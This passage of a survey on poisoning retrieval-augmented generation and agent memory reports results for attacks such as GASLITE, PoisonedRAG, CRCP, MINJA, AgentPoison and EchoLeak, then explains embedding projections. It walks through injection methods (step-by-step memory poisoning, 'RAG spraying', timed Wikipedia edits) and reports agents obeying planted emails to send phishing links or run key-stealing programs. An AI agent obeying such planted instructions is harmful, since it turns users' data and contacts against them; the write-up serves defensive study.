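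Ben-Tov and Sharif tested poisoned text in OpenWebUI, a complete application for chatting with a language model about one's own documents. They uploaded the seven Harry Potter books and inserted ten GASLITE passages, each containing a negative statement about Harry, at random places in the first book. They had made these passages for an earlier experiment with MS MARCO queries, using the weights of MiniLM, OpenWebUI's default embedding model. The application chunked the books by its own rules, so poisoned text often ended up in the same chunk as text from the novel.

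GPT-4 wrote 20 questions about how the books portray Harry. The application retrieved poisoned text among its top three chunks for 65% of the questions, and GPT-4o-mini answered negatively for 35%. When Ben-Tov and Sharif inserted the negative statement without the optimised text, the figures were 5% and 0%.

The application retrieved poisoned text for 13 questions, and the model gave 7 negative answers. If all 7 came from those 13 questions, the model followed the poisoned text about half the time. With only 20 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the share of negative answers is wide, from about 18% to 57%.

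The attack worked surprisingly well on MiniLM, which had been one of the hardest models to poison in the topic tests. A likely reason is that it faced weaker competition from other passages. MS MARCO has millions of web passages, some of which directly answer questions about Harry Potter, while a novel rarely states how people regard its hero.

### Adding keyword search

Many systems use hybrid search, which ranks passages by a combination of their embedding and BM25 scores. Hybrid search should be harder to fool with text optimised only for its embedding score. In the invented example below, both scores run from 0 to 1 and count equally.

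| Passage | Embedding score | Keyword score | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd string optimised for the embedding | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Genuine answer | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Copied question and false claim | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

The odd string ranks first by embedding alone but last in the combined ranking. The copied question ranks high in both, since it contains every word the user typed. Hybrid search would therefore probably help most against attacks on many queries at once, because one passage can't contain all the words that different users will type. It would help much less when the attacker knows the question.

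The experiments discussed here don't establish how large these effects are. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test their attack on hybrid search or reranking. The 2023 attack failed against BM25, which suggests that keyword matching can stop some optimised passages, but an attacker who expected a hybrid system could optimise for both the keyword and embedding scores.

### Does a reranker remove the poison?

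Nie and colleagues compared a simple pipeline, which only retrieved passages and generated an answer, with one that also chunked the documents and used a reranker, which reads each retrieved passage together with the question. They tested their own attack, CRCP, and three published ones: PoisonedRAG and The RAG Paradox, which are black-box, and Joint-GCG, which optimises a passage for the retriever and the language model together. The table gives answer success rates on Natural Questions with GPT-4o.

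| Attack | Retrieval and generation only | With chunking and reranking |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 88% | 13% |
| The RAG Paradox | 90% | 15% |
| Joint-GCG | 94% | 32% |
| CRCP | 93% | 92% |

The older attacks failed about as often on HotpotQA and MS MARCO, and with five other language models. If these results hold up, most published success rates greatly overstate how often the same passages would succeed in a pipeline with these two stages.

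However, the comparison adds chunking and reranking together, so the table doesn't show which stage stopped the attacks. Nie and colleagues argue that rerankers favor coherent passages that answer the question. That might explain why oddly worded passages fail, but a PoisonedRAG passage repeats the question and then directly answers it. There is no obvious reason why a reranker would rank such a passage below a genuine one, unless chunking has already separated the two parts.

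CRCP was designed for the longer pipeline. It optimises each passage for both the retriever and a reranker, and makes each part of the document understandable on its own. The attacker doesn't know the operator's exact chunk size, but has the weights of a similar reranker or can at least get scores from one.

Removing one component of the attack at a time lowered answer success for GPT-4o from 92% to 43% without the coherence component, 56% without the reranker component and 61% without the chunk-boundary component. The paper's text, however, calls the reranker component the most important and gives much smaller losses for the other two. Because of this contradiction and the unexplained similarity ratios, the results need independent replication.

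CRCP's success also depended on how the operator computed chunk vectors. With 128-character chunks, it succeeded 80% to 86% of the time when the model embedded each chunk separately, and 70% to 77% of the time with late chunking. In late chunking, the model reads the entire document before the software divides its token vectors into chunks. Each chunk's vector therefore also reflects the surrounding text, which probably dilutes the attacker's wording. With 512-character chunks, CRCP succeeded around 90% of the time with either method.

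### True passages in the way

A poisoned passage that survives these stages may reach the language model alongside true ones. To test how much this matters, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, expanded five standard datasets with more passages containing the correct answer, making a medium and a large version of each. Contriever retrieved the top five passages by cosine similarity, and GPT-4o-mini generated an answer from them.

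Each cell in the next table gives a retrieval F1 score followed by the answer success rate on Natural Questions. F1 combines the share of retrieved passages that are poisoned with the share of poisoned passages that the system retrieves.

| Attack | Original | Medium expansion | Large expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 0.96 / 62% | 0.48 / 11% | 0.19 / 3% |
| CorruptRAG, first version | 0.86 / 89% | 0.07 / 14% | 0.00 / 0% |
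| CorruptRAG, rewritten | 0.95 / 88% | 0.40 / 50% | 0.17 / 20% |

The extra passages weakened the attacks by displacing poisoned passages from the top five and by giving the language model more evidence for the correct answer. In the medium expansion, PoisonedRAG's retrieval score fell by half, but its answer success fell by more than four-fifths.

The rewritten version of CorruptRAG remained the most effective. On MS MARCO, it still changed 44% of answers in the large expansion, compared with 8% for PoisonedRAG. A poisoned passage that explains why other sources are wrong can evidently change an answer without outnumbering them.

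Retrieving more passages (a larger k) had little effect on most attacks in the original Natural Questions, because the additional passages were mostly irrelevant. In the expanded versions, a larger k brought in more poisoned passages but generally didn't raise answer success, since it also brought in more correct answers. CorruptRAG was again an exception, doing better with a larger k in the medium expansion.

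Zhang and colleagues suggest adding correct passages to the corpus as a simple defence. To do this deliberately, an operator would have to know which questions an attacker will target and what the right answers are. Popular questions that many sources answer correctly may already have this protection, but obscure questions would have less of it.

The benchmark also didn't include GASLITE. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested this attack against heavy competition by promoting an invented phone brand. They had a language model write 150 questions that a phone buyer might ask, and used about half of them to make ten passages for E5. They added these to MS MARCO, along with 200 passages promoting real brands. Some of the 200 directly answered the questions.

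Ten plain copies of the advertisement never reached the top ten for the unused questions, but the optimised versions reached it for 76.2% of them. The iPhone, which had relevant keywords in about 115,000 passages, appeared for 75.0%. The established brands hardly lost any visibility, since a top ten has room for several. The advertisement was openly absurd, and one of its selling points was that the phone deletes the owner's most important photos. The test measured only retrieval, so it's unknown whether a language model would have recommended the phone.

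### Several attackers, one question

Several attackers may try to manipulate the answer to the same question, as supporters of different parties might during an election. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested seven attacks alone and against each other. In each round of the competition, they picked a question and a random group of at least two attacks, and gave each attack a different false answer to promote. They then repeated the round with the answers swapped, so that no attack benefited from having a more believable answer.

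The table shows answer success rates for five of the attacks. CorpusPoison is the 2023 attack by Zhong and colleagues, and AdvDecoding is another method of optimising the text.

| Attack | Alone | In competition |
|---|---|---|
| GASLITE | 87% | 58% |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | 84% | 12% |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 74% | 8% |
| AdvDecoding | 49% | 11% |
| CorpusPoison | 41% | 6% |

Some decline is inevitable, because the attackers want different answers. If four equally good attackers always fooled the model into giving exactly one of their answers, each would succeed 25% of the time. But retrieval also became much harder. Black-box PoisonedRAG's F1 retrieval score fell from 0.97 to 0.10, while GASLITE's stayed above 0.99. GASLITE probably did better because its passages can be closer to a question than a text that copies the question and then adds a claim.

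Chen and colleagues also estimated a strength θ for each attack with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of ranking chess players and sports teams. The probability that attack A beats attack B is

exp(θ_A) / ( exp(θ_A) + exp(θ_B) )

GASLITE has a θ of 1.69 and white-box PoisonedRAG has 0.11, which gives GASLITE an 83% chance of beating it. AdvDecoding has a 52% chance of beating black-box PoisonedRAG, even though its success rate was 25 percentage points lower when each attack was used alone. Ranking attacks by how well they do alone can therefore be misleading.

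The results for GASLITE are less consistent than they appear in the table. In separate tests with two, three or four attackers, its answer success stayed above 80%, but its retrieval score with four attackers was only about 0.2. It isn't clear why the random competition gave such different results.

Competition among attackers doesn't protect the user. An attacker's low success rate may just mean that the model gave another attacker's false answer. Finding out whether users benefit would require measuring how often the model answered correctly.

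### What the language model does with the passage

In 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested ten language models on the same poisoned passages and found all of them vulnerable. Anthropic's Claude was clearly the most resistant, particularly to passages promoting a false answer chosen by the attacker. The choice of model can therefore affect whether an attack succeeds, even when the retriever is the same.

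They also tested the passages on more elaborate RAG designs, several of which search along multiple paths or repeat the search to refine an answer. Many remained vulnerable because the model still relied on what the search returned. FLARE, which searches only when the model seems to need information, was much more robust because it often didn't retrieve the poisoned passage. Attacks also worked less well in multi-turn conversations, where the system rewrote each question using the earlier conversation, so the query no longer matched the one the attacker had expected.

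An email experiment by Chang and colleagues separates retrieval from its consequences most clearly. They used real, publicly released emails from the energy company Enron and had a language model write ten questions that the owner of one mailbox might ask. An AI agent that could search the mailbox, send email and run programs then answered the questions. For each question, the attacker had sent one email with an instruction to the agent. In the version shown here, the email opened with an optimised string and a copy of the question.

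The agents often reworded the question before searching, but the poisoned email still reached the top five 98% to 100% of the time. How often the agent then carried out each instruction varied widely, as the table shows.

| Instruction in the email | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Give a fixed answer | 16% | 4% |
| Include a phishing link in an email | 84% | 74% |
| Copy the instruction into that email, so that it spreads | 18% | 64% |
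| Send a phishing link to all contacts | 98% | 84% |
| Run a program that steals login keys | 2% | 22% |
| Run the same program, in a system of several agents | 80% | 36% |

GPT-4o almost never ran the program as a single agent, but did so 80% of the time when several agents shared the work. Chang et al. suggest that the agent that ran programs treated the request as coming from a trusted colleague, because it had seen neither the email nor the user's question. GPT-4o-mini also became more vulnerable in the multi-agent system, though by less. A model's resistance to the attack in one set-up is therefore poor evidence of how it will behave in another.

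The optimised string wasn't essential for retrieval in most of these tests. An email with just a copy of the question reached the top five every time, except in the test of the self-spreading instruction, where it did so about 60% of the time. In the multi-agent system, this simpler email got GPT-4o to run the program 56% of the time, compared with 80% for the optimised version. The system retrieved both versions every time, so the difference must come from chance or from the wording's effect on the language model. With ten questions and five runs of each, chance could explain part of it.

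## Where can outsiders insert text, and what has been observed in deployed systems?

The attacker in Chang and colleagues' email experiment needed no access to the mailbox, since anyone who knows an address can send a message to it. Corpora differ in how easily outsiders can add text and how long that text stays there.

| Route | Who can write | How long the text stays |
|---|---|---|
| Public wikis | Almost anyone | Until an editor reverts it, or longer in a saved copy |
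| Forums and comment sections | Usually anyone with an account | Until a moderator deletes it |
| Crawled web pages | The site's owner, who may have bought the address recently | As long as the owner likes |
| Incoming email | Anyone who knows the address | Until the recipient deletes it |
| Shared workplace documents | Employees, sometimes guests and contractors | Often years |
| Support tickets | Customers, or anyone who can fill in the form | As long as the company keeps its records |
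| Agent memory | The agent itself, based on what it reads | Until someone deletes it or it expires |

Deleting a false passage from its source doesn't always end the attack, because the search index holds a copy. The system can keep returning the passage until the operator updates the index.

### Timed edits and expired addresses

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, worked out how an attacker could get false text into a training set through Wikipedia, even though volunteers usually undo vandalism there within minutes. Developers normally train on a downloaded snapshot rather than the live site, and Wikipedia makes a snapshot of the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month. If a false edit is live when the snapshot program copies the article, it stays in that snapshot even if an editor removes it from the site soon afterwards.

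The program takes nearly a day and goes through the articles in a predictable order. Carlini and colleagues could predict from earlier snapshots when it would reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour. They also used 18 months of edit history to estimate how long bad edits survive. Of the edits that editors reverted, about half were gone after 5 minutes, but roughly a third lasted more than an hour and 10% lasted more than a day.

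From these figures they estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles in a snapshot. This is the average chance that one well-timed edit to an article would get into the snapshot, not the share of articles that are vulnerable. In 35 other languages, the median was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%. Carlini and colleagues made no edits themselves, and anyone who tried to edit every article would run into Wikipedia's rate limits and bans. But their estimate used cautious assumptions about timing and allowed the attacker only one attempt per article.

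The estimate is for training data, but it should also apply to a search corpus built from the same snapshots. One difference is that the operator of a search corpus can remove the false text by loading a later snapshot. Someone poisoning a search corpus may need only one article, and can choose one that few editors watch. If a system searches the live site, a false edit usually works only until someone reverts it.

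Anyone can also buy an expired domain name and publish whatever they like at its old addresses. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either of two large training sets. They looked for signs that someone had already done this and found none. A crawler that collects text for a search corpus has the same weakness if its operator trusts an address because of what it used to contain.

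### A corpus that the system writes itself

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps, using tools such as a browser or a database. Many agents keep a long-term memory so that they can use what they learned in earlier sessions. This memory is also a corpus, but the agent writes the passages. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agent memory, describes the process with two formulas:

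Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Here τₜ is the record of session t, including any web pages and tool results the agent read, and U is the procedure that turns this record into an updated memory, Mₜ. Before a session, the retrieval step ρ uses the user's request, xₜ, to select cₜ, a part of the existing memory. If the agent reads a false claim about the museum's opening hours in session 3, the claim is part of τ₃ and may end up in M₃. From session 4 on, the agent can retrieve it without returning to the page.

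So the attacker must also get the agent to save the text. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways this can happen. The text may contain an instruction to save it, or it may fit a standing rule to save anything relevant. It may also be carried over when the agent summarises a long session to save space, or when it turns a finished task into a reusable procedure.

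In tests on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, these attacks succeeded about 50% of the time on average. By the paper's definition, an attack succeeds once the attacker's text or a paraphrase of it is in the agent's memory. To change the agent's behaviour, the text must also be retrieved and acted on, so changes in behaviour may be rarer.

Text can also lose its source information when an agent saves it to memory. An email in a mailbox still has a sender, but Dash and colleagues found that current agents have no robust way to track where a memory came from. The agent later treats the memory as trusted knowledge.

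Poisoning an agent's memory may take a long time to have a visible effect. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories* describes a study of 2,614 simulated attacks. In some, the agent behaved normally for much of the interaction, and tests that looked only at individual steps could miss the attack.

### Attacks on memory, with and without honest records

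Early work assumed that the attacker could write to the memory directly. *AgentPoison* (2024) combined poisoned records with an optimised trigger, a short piece of text that must appear in the user's query. The trigger moves every query that contains it into one small region of the embedding space, and the attacker puts the poisoned records there.

Varied queries normally have no single point close to all of them where an attacker could place a record, but the trigger creates one. Suppose two unrelated queries are at (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), so their cosine is 0, and the trigger adds (0, 0, 3) to each. The new vectors, (1, 0, 3) and (0, 1, 3), have a cosine of 0.9. A poisoned record at (0, 0, 1) has a cosine of 0.95 with both, but 0 with the same queries without the trigger.

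*AgentPoison* tested this on three agents. According to *SMSR* (2026), a paper on defending agent memory, the attack succeeded end to end 62.6% of the time. The attack is demanding because the attacker needs both write access to the memory and a way to get the trigger into somebody else's query.

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, dropped both requirements. In their attack, MINJA, the attacker is an ordinary user of an agent whose memory all users share. Each record consists of a past query and the agent's reasoning. For a new query, the agent retrieves the records with the most similar queries and uses them as examples. With a hospital agent and two patients, A and B, the attack goes roughly like this:

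1. The attacker asks an ordinary question about patient A and adds a false note that A's data is now stored under B.
2. The agent follows the note, looks up B, and saves the question with its reasoning.
3. The attacker asks again with a shorter note. The agent can now retrieve the earlier record as an example, so it needs less prompting to make the same mistake.
4. Eventually the note is gone, and the memory contains a plain question about A with reasoning that looks up B.

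When a doctor later asks about patient A, the plain question meets the retrieval condition and the stored reasoning meets the generation condition.

Dong and colleagues tested MINJA on a medical agent, a shopping agent and a question-answering agent, using GPT-4 and GPT-4o. On average, the agents produced the intended false reasoning for 98.2% of the attacker's queries and 76.8% of the victims' later queries. The rate for victims' queries ranged from 57% on MIMIC-III, a database of hospital records, to 99% for the shopping agent with GPT-4o. Results were similar across six embedding models, including DPR and MiniLM.

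The set-up favoured the attacker, though. The memory started out empty or with four honest records, and the 30 to 50 honest queries during the attack were unrelated to the victim. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of honest queries from 25 to 100, attack success on MIMIC-III fell from 69% to 31%, but it stayed above 80% in two other tests. The attack also relies on users sharing a memory. If each user has a separate one, the attacker first has to get into the victim's account.

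Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, tested the attack on a medical agent whose memory already held six honest records, two of them about the victim. Attack success fell from 62% with an empty memory to 6.67% with GPT-4o-mini, and from 53% to 0% with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The Llama agent still accepted nearly all the malicious records, but the model evidently followed the honest examples.

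Retrieving ten records instead of three raised the success rate to 38% with GPT-4o-mini and 27% with Llama. But the attacker had added only four malicious records to the six legitimate ones, so retrieving ten may have returned nearly the whole memory.

This is good evidence that an empty memory exaggerates the danger, but 6.67% isn't a reliable estimate for other systems. The experiment used one pair of patients. The agent also compared queries by edit distance instead of embeddings. Edit distance is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another, so it penalises every extra word, and both of the attacker's queries still included part of the false note. In MINJA, the attacker shortens the note until it is gone, which avoids this problem.

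Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues expect the attack to be much harder in a real hospital, where the memory could hold millions of records. The drop that Dong and colleagues found on MIMIC-III is consistent with this. They suggest that its queries are short and worded similarly across patients, so records about other patients can be retrieved instead of the malicious ones. In their other two tests, adding honest records made little difference, so a memory's size alone may not protect it.

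Some attacks through web pages also depend on unrealistic assumptions. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) points out that one of them, Zombie Agents, works only if the agent stores the same text hundreds of times. A memory that discards duplicates would stop it.

### Cases on deployed products

The closest case to the attacks on embeddings is EchoLeak, which security researchers at Aim Labs demonstrated against Microsoft 365 Copilot. Ravia (2025) explains the attack in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, files, internal sites and chats, so the same search can retrieve both a stranger's email and confidential documents.

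Aim Labs sent an email containing instructions. If Copilot retrieved the email while answering an employee's later question, the instructions made Copilot put confidential data into the address of an image. The employee's browser then sent the data to the attacker when it tried to load the image, without the employee having to click anything.

For this to work, Copilot first had to retrieve the email. Aim Labs wrote a long email, which the system would split into chunks, so that it would cover more of the embedding space than a short one. Each section had a heading on a different workplace topic, such as onboarding or leave, and repeated the same instructions.

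Ravia calls this "RAG spraying". It resembles the attacks that divide queries into groups and aim a passage at each, but it doesn't optimise the text. Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, though Ravia doesn't give a success rate.

It isn't certain that embeddings were responsible. Ravia assumed a vector database for simplicity and acknowledged that Copilot might not use one. Keyword search could also have matched the headings.

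Aim Labs considered spreading the chunks further by altering their spelling. In a test with OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, altering a text's spelling lowered its cosine similarity with the original to as little as 0.7. That was lower than the similarity between a phrase about greeting cards and one about the philosophy of science, another sign of how crowded an embedding space can be. Aim Labs didn't try this on Copilot because it didn't know which embedding model Copilot used.

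Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Willison (2025) noted on 11 June that the fix was in place. According to Ravia, Microsoft confirmed that the flaw had affected no customers.

The clearest evidence of real use comes from a vendor, Microsoft (2026), which reported in February that companies were trying to plant recommendations for themselves in the memories of AI assistants. Over 60 days, its researchers found 50 different prompts from 31 companies in links that appeared in email traffic. Some links were behind buttons that offered to summarise a web page. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a pre-filled prompt that included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source.

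All the companies were real businesses, and Microsoft traced the practice to freely available tools marketed as improving visibility in AI answers. The count covers attempts, whose effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and the report gives no success rate. The companies did not have to manipulate a retriever, because users delivered the prompt themselves by clicking.

Other cases are demonstrations by researchers. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, Idan Habler of Cisco describes MemoryTrap, a way to alter the memory of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. One poisoned item could spread to other sessions, users and subagents. The flaw has a fix. Habler doesn't attribute the attack to embedding retrieval. Dash and colleagues also list cases involving Google's Gemini and Amazon Bedrock as real-world incidents, but these too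 came from security researchers.

TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a scenario from the security company Forcepoint in which an assistant reads hidden text on a web page and, a month later, recommends a fake travel service when the user's flight is cancelled. The scenario is a threat model, not an observed attack, although TechRadar also reports demonstrations against ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot.

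None of these reports describes a criminal attack on a retrieval system. In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji of the security company Conscia says that attackers don't yet use memory poisoning widely and that most demonstrations come from researchers. Targeted attacks may also go unnoticed, as PoisonedRAG's tests suggested.

The reports on commercial products also don't show that an attacker exploited an embedding model. Ben-Tov and Sharif did exploit one in a complete application, OpenWebUI, but they attacked their own installation.

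Manipulation of ordinary web search is even harder to interpret. Website owners have long used links, citations and social media to push pages up the rankings, and some criminals use similar methods to spread malware. An assistant that searches the web may repeat a false claim from such a page. But search companies don't fully disclose how they rank pages, so the false answer could be due to links, keywords, embeddings or a combination.

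### Official classifications

OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, publishes a widely used list of the ten main security risks for language-model applications. One entry in the 2025 edition, *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, covers harmful content that someone inserts into a retrieval system, deliberately or by accident, and unauthorised access to sensitive information. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* reports that the 2026 edition kept all ten categories but reordered eight of them. OWASP released a separate list for autonomous agents in December 2025.

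An attack on a retrieval system may be classified as something other than poisoning. Ravia, for example, classifies EchoLeak mainly as indirect prompt injection, in which instructions reach the model through outside content. Prompt injection ranked first on OWASP's 2025 list of risks for LLM applications.

MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, lists memory poisoning under the code AML.T0080. Microsoft classified the promotional links under that code and under AML.T0051, the code for prompt injection. *EchoLeak* (2025), an academic case study of the Copilot flaw, cites the US standards agency NIST as calling indirect prompt injection "generative AI's greatest security flaw".

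## What do two-dimensional pictures of embeddings show, and what do they distort?

An operator who suspects that someone has tampered with a corpus may want to see a picture of it. A screen can't display vectors of 768 numbers, so software computes two new coordinates for each passage and draws the passage as a dot. This drawing, called a projection, gives a quick overview of the topics in the corpus, but it has to discard most of the information about distances. The usual methods, PCA, t-SNE and UMAP, don't all discard the same information.

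### PCA keeps the widest directions

Principal component analysis (PCA) dates from the early 20th century. It looks for the direction along which the embeddings vary most. If c is the centroid of all the embeddings, the first direction is the vector w of length 1 that maximises the variance

average of (w · (x − c))²

over every embedding x. The second direction maximises the same average among directions at right angles to the first. A passage's two coordinates in the picture are the dot products of x − c with these two directions.

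The five passages from the clustering example illustrate this. The two on opening hours were at (0, 0) and (0, 2), the two on ticket prices at (4, 0) and (4, 2), and the bread recipe at (10, 1). The variance is 13.44 horizontally, which is 94% of the total, and 0.8 vertically, so PCA's first direction is the horizontal one. If we keep only that direction, the passages land at 0, 0, 4, 4 and 10 (ignoring the shift by c). The three subjects stay separate, but the two passages on opening hours, which were 2 apart, now coincide.

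PCA can shorten the distance between two passages but never lengthen it, so dots that are far apart in the picture represent passages at least that far apart in the full space. Passages that differ greatly in the directions PCA discards may still appear as dots close together.

With text, the discarded directions usually hold most of the variance. In *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) plotted 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, each with an embedding of 768 numbers. The first two directions held only 6.6% of the variance. The average squared distance between points is proportional to the variance, so a typical distance shrank to about √0.066, or 26%, of its real value. The picture was a fuzzy cloud without useful structure. In a collection of mouse brain cells, the first two directions held 49% of the variance,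 and PCA clearly separated the three main classes of cell. A PCA plot is hard to interpret without the percentage of variance it shows.

### t-SNE and UMAP keep neighbours

Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced t-SNE in 2008. It gives up on preserving most distances and tries to keep each passage near its neighbours. It starts by turning distances into probabilities. For passage i, the probability of choosing passage j as a neighbour is

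p(j|i) = exp(−|xᵢ − xⱼ|² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−|xᵢ − xₖ|² / 2σᵢ²)

where k runs over all passages except i. The number σᵢ controls how fast the probability falls with distance. Users don't set it directly. They choose a perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours each passage should have, and the program adjusts σᵢ for each passage until

2^H = perplexity, where H = −Σⱼ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i)

Suppose the other passages are at squared distances of 1, 1 and 4 from passage i. The table shows the effect of two values of 2σ².

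| 2σ² | Probabilities | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49, 0.49, 0.02 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 0.36, 0.36, 0.27 | 3.0 |

With the lower perplexity, passage i has two neighbours and practically ignores the third passage. With the higher one, all three count.

The program then combines the two probabilities for each pair into pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n, where n is the number of passages. If the dots are at yᵢ and yⱼ, their closeness in the picture is

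qᵢⱼ = (1 + |yᵢ − yⱼ|²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + |yₖ − yₗ|²)⁻¹

with the sum running over all pairs of different dots. The program moves the dots around to minimise

Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

This sum punishes some mistakes more than others. A pair with p = 0.1 and q = 0.01, which means neighbours that ended up far apart, adds 0.23. A pair with p = 0.01 and q = 0.1, which means strangers that ended up close, changes the sum by only −0.02. (The total can't go below 0, because the p's and the q's each add up to 1, so strangers that are too close cost something indirectly.)

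McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, use a graph instead. The program links each passage to its k nearest neighbours and gives the link from i to j the weight

exp(−(d(i, j) − ρᵢ) / σᵢ)

where d is the distance, ρᵢ is the distance from i to its nearest neighbour, and σᵢ makes the k weights add up to log₂ k. If a link has weight 0.5 in one direction and 0.8 in the other, the pair gets 0.5 + 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. The program then arranges the dots to minimise

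Σ [ μ log(μ/ν) + (1 − μ) log((1 − μ)/(1 − ν)) ]

Here μ is a pair's weight and ν is a number between 0 and 1 that falls as the two dots move apart. The first term penalises neighbours that are far apart in the picture, and the second penalises non-neighbours that are close together.

In UMAP, the number of neighbours has much the same effect as perplexity. Small values show fine detail but tend to break the picture into many pieces, while large values show the broad arrangement and blur the detail. Another setting, the minimum distance, controls how tightly dots can pack together.

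De Bodt and colleagues found t-SNE and UMAP far more informative than PCA on the Wikipedia paragraphs. Both methods produced pictures with many clusters on recognisable topics, such as video games or mathematics. UMAP separated the larger topics more clearly because it pulls neighbours together more strongly. t-SNE emphasised smaller groups, such as the paragraphs about a single country.

### Four points that don't fit on a page

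If four passages, about a museum, rye bread, mortgages and frogs, have a cosine of 0 between every pair, all six distances between them are √2. The four points are then the corners of a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four identical triangular faces.

Three of these points can be drawn on a page as a triangle with equal sides, but the fourth can't be added at the right distance from the others. The only point on the page at the same distance from all three corners is the middle of the triangle, which is too close to them. The table shows three imperfect ways to draw the four points, scaled so that the shortest distance is 1.

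| Drawing | Longest distance | False impression |
|---|---|---|
| A square | 1.41 | Each passage is closer to two of the others than to the third |
| Two triangles with a shared side | 1.73 | One pair is much less alike than the rest |
| A triangle with a dot in the middle | 1.73 | One passage is everyone's nearest neighbour |

The square is the best possible drawing, because any four points on a page include three that form an angle of at least 90°, and the side opposite that angle is at least √2 times as long as the shorter of the other two sides. In the square, frogs might look closer to mortgages than to museums, even though their embeddings are no closer. In the last drawing, one passage looks like a hub only because the program placed it in the middle.

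The problem grows with the number of points. If n dots are at least a distance m apart, discs of radius m/2 around them don't overlap, so the longest distance between two dots is at least m(√n − 1)/2. In a picture of 10,000 equidistant passages, the farthest pair must therefore be at least 49.5 times as far apart as the closest pair. Real corpora come fairly close to this case, since unrelated texts in a space with hundreds of dimensions all have similar cosines with one another.

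Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025) show in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization* that a two-dimensional picture usually cannot keep neighbours closer together than non-neighbours, even if it does not have to preserve the distances themselves. They cite a 1989 theorem about graphs that record which points are neighbours. For n points, where n is at least 37, all but a fraction 1/n of the possible graphs need at least n/15 dimensions to place neighbours, and only neighbours, within a fixed distance of each other. For 150 points, that is at least 10 dimensions. The paper's own proofs allow some overlap between the distances separating neighbours and those separating non-neighbours, but the required number of dimensions still grows with the logarithm of n, even when the data has strong clusters.

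These results don't apply directly to a collection of texts, because most possible graphs are random and a collection of texts is more orderly. The proofs also don't establish how many neighbour relations a picture must get wrong, and experiments are more useful for that.

### Sizes, gaps and false islands

In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) ran t-SNE on artificial data whose true shape they knew. In one test, two clusters came out about the same size although one was ten times as spread out as the other. This happens because t-SNE gives each point its own neighborhood width, σᵢ, which is larger where points are sparse, so it expands dense clusters and contracts loose ones.

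Another test had three clusters of 50 points, with one pair five times as far apart as another. At a perplexity of 50, the picture showed the arrangement well, but at lower values the clusters looked equally far apart. When each cluster had 200 points, none of the perplexities tested gave a good picture. Real data has clusters of many sizes, so a single perplexity may not suit them all.

t-SNE can also show clusters that don't exist. Wattenberg and colleagues drew 500 random points from a single cloud in 100 dimensions. At a perplexity of 2, the plot showed dramatic clumps. Van der Maaten and Hinton recommended values between 5 and 50, but a user who tries one setting after another until structure appears could easily pick a misleading one.

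t-SNE can exaggerate clusters for reasons other than low perplexity. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) builds on the fact that adding the same constant C to every squared distance doesn't change p(j|i). It multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by exp(−C/2σᵢ²), which cancels out. Multiplying all distances by a constant doesn't change p(j|i) either, because σᵢ scales with them.

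For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 minus twice the cosine. Compare two collections, each with several topics:

| | Cosine within a topic | Cosine between topics | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|
| First collection | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Second collection | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

The squared distances are 0.2 and 1.8 in the first collection, and 1.0 and 1.1 in the second. Dividing the first pair by 16 and adding 0.9875 gives the second pair, so t-SNE can produce the same pictures for both. An attacker who wants a text from one topic to pass for another would have to move its embedding far in the first collection but hardly at all in the second, and the picture wouldn't show this difference.

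Bergam and colleagues prove that any t-SNE picture with perfectly separated clusters could also have come from data with almost no separation. They also took 200 equidistant points, changed the squared distances by no more than 1%, and got very different pictures depending on which changes they made.

The clusters in the second collection are real but faint, because adding a constant to all squared distances doesn't change which passages are nearest to which. Ignoring the constant may even help by filtering out noise that affects all distances equally.

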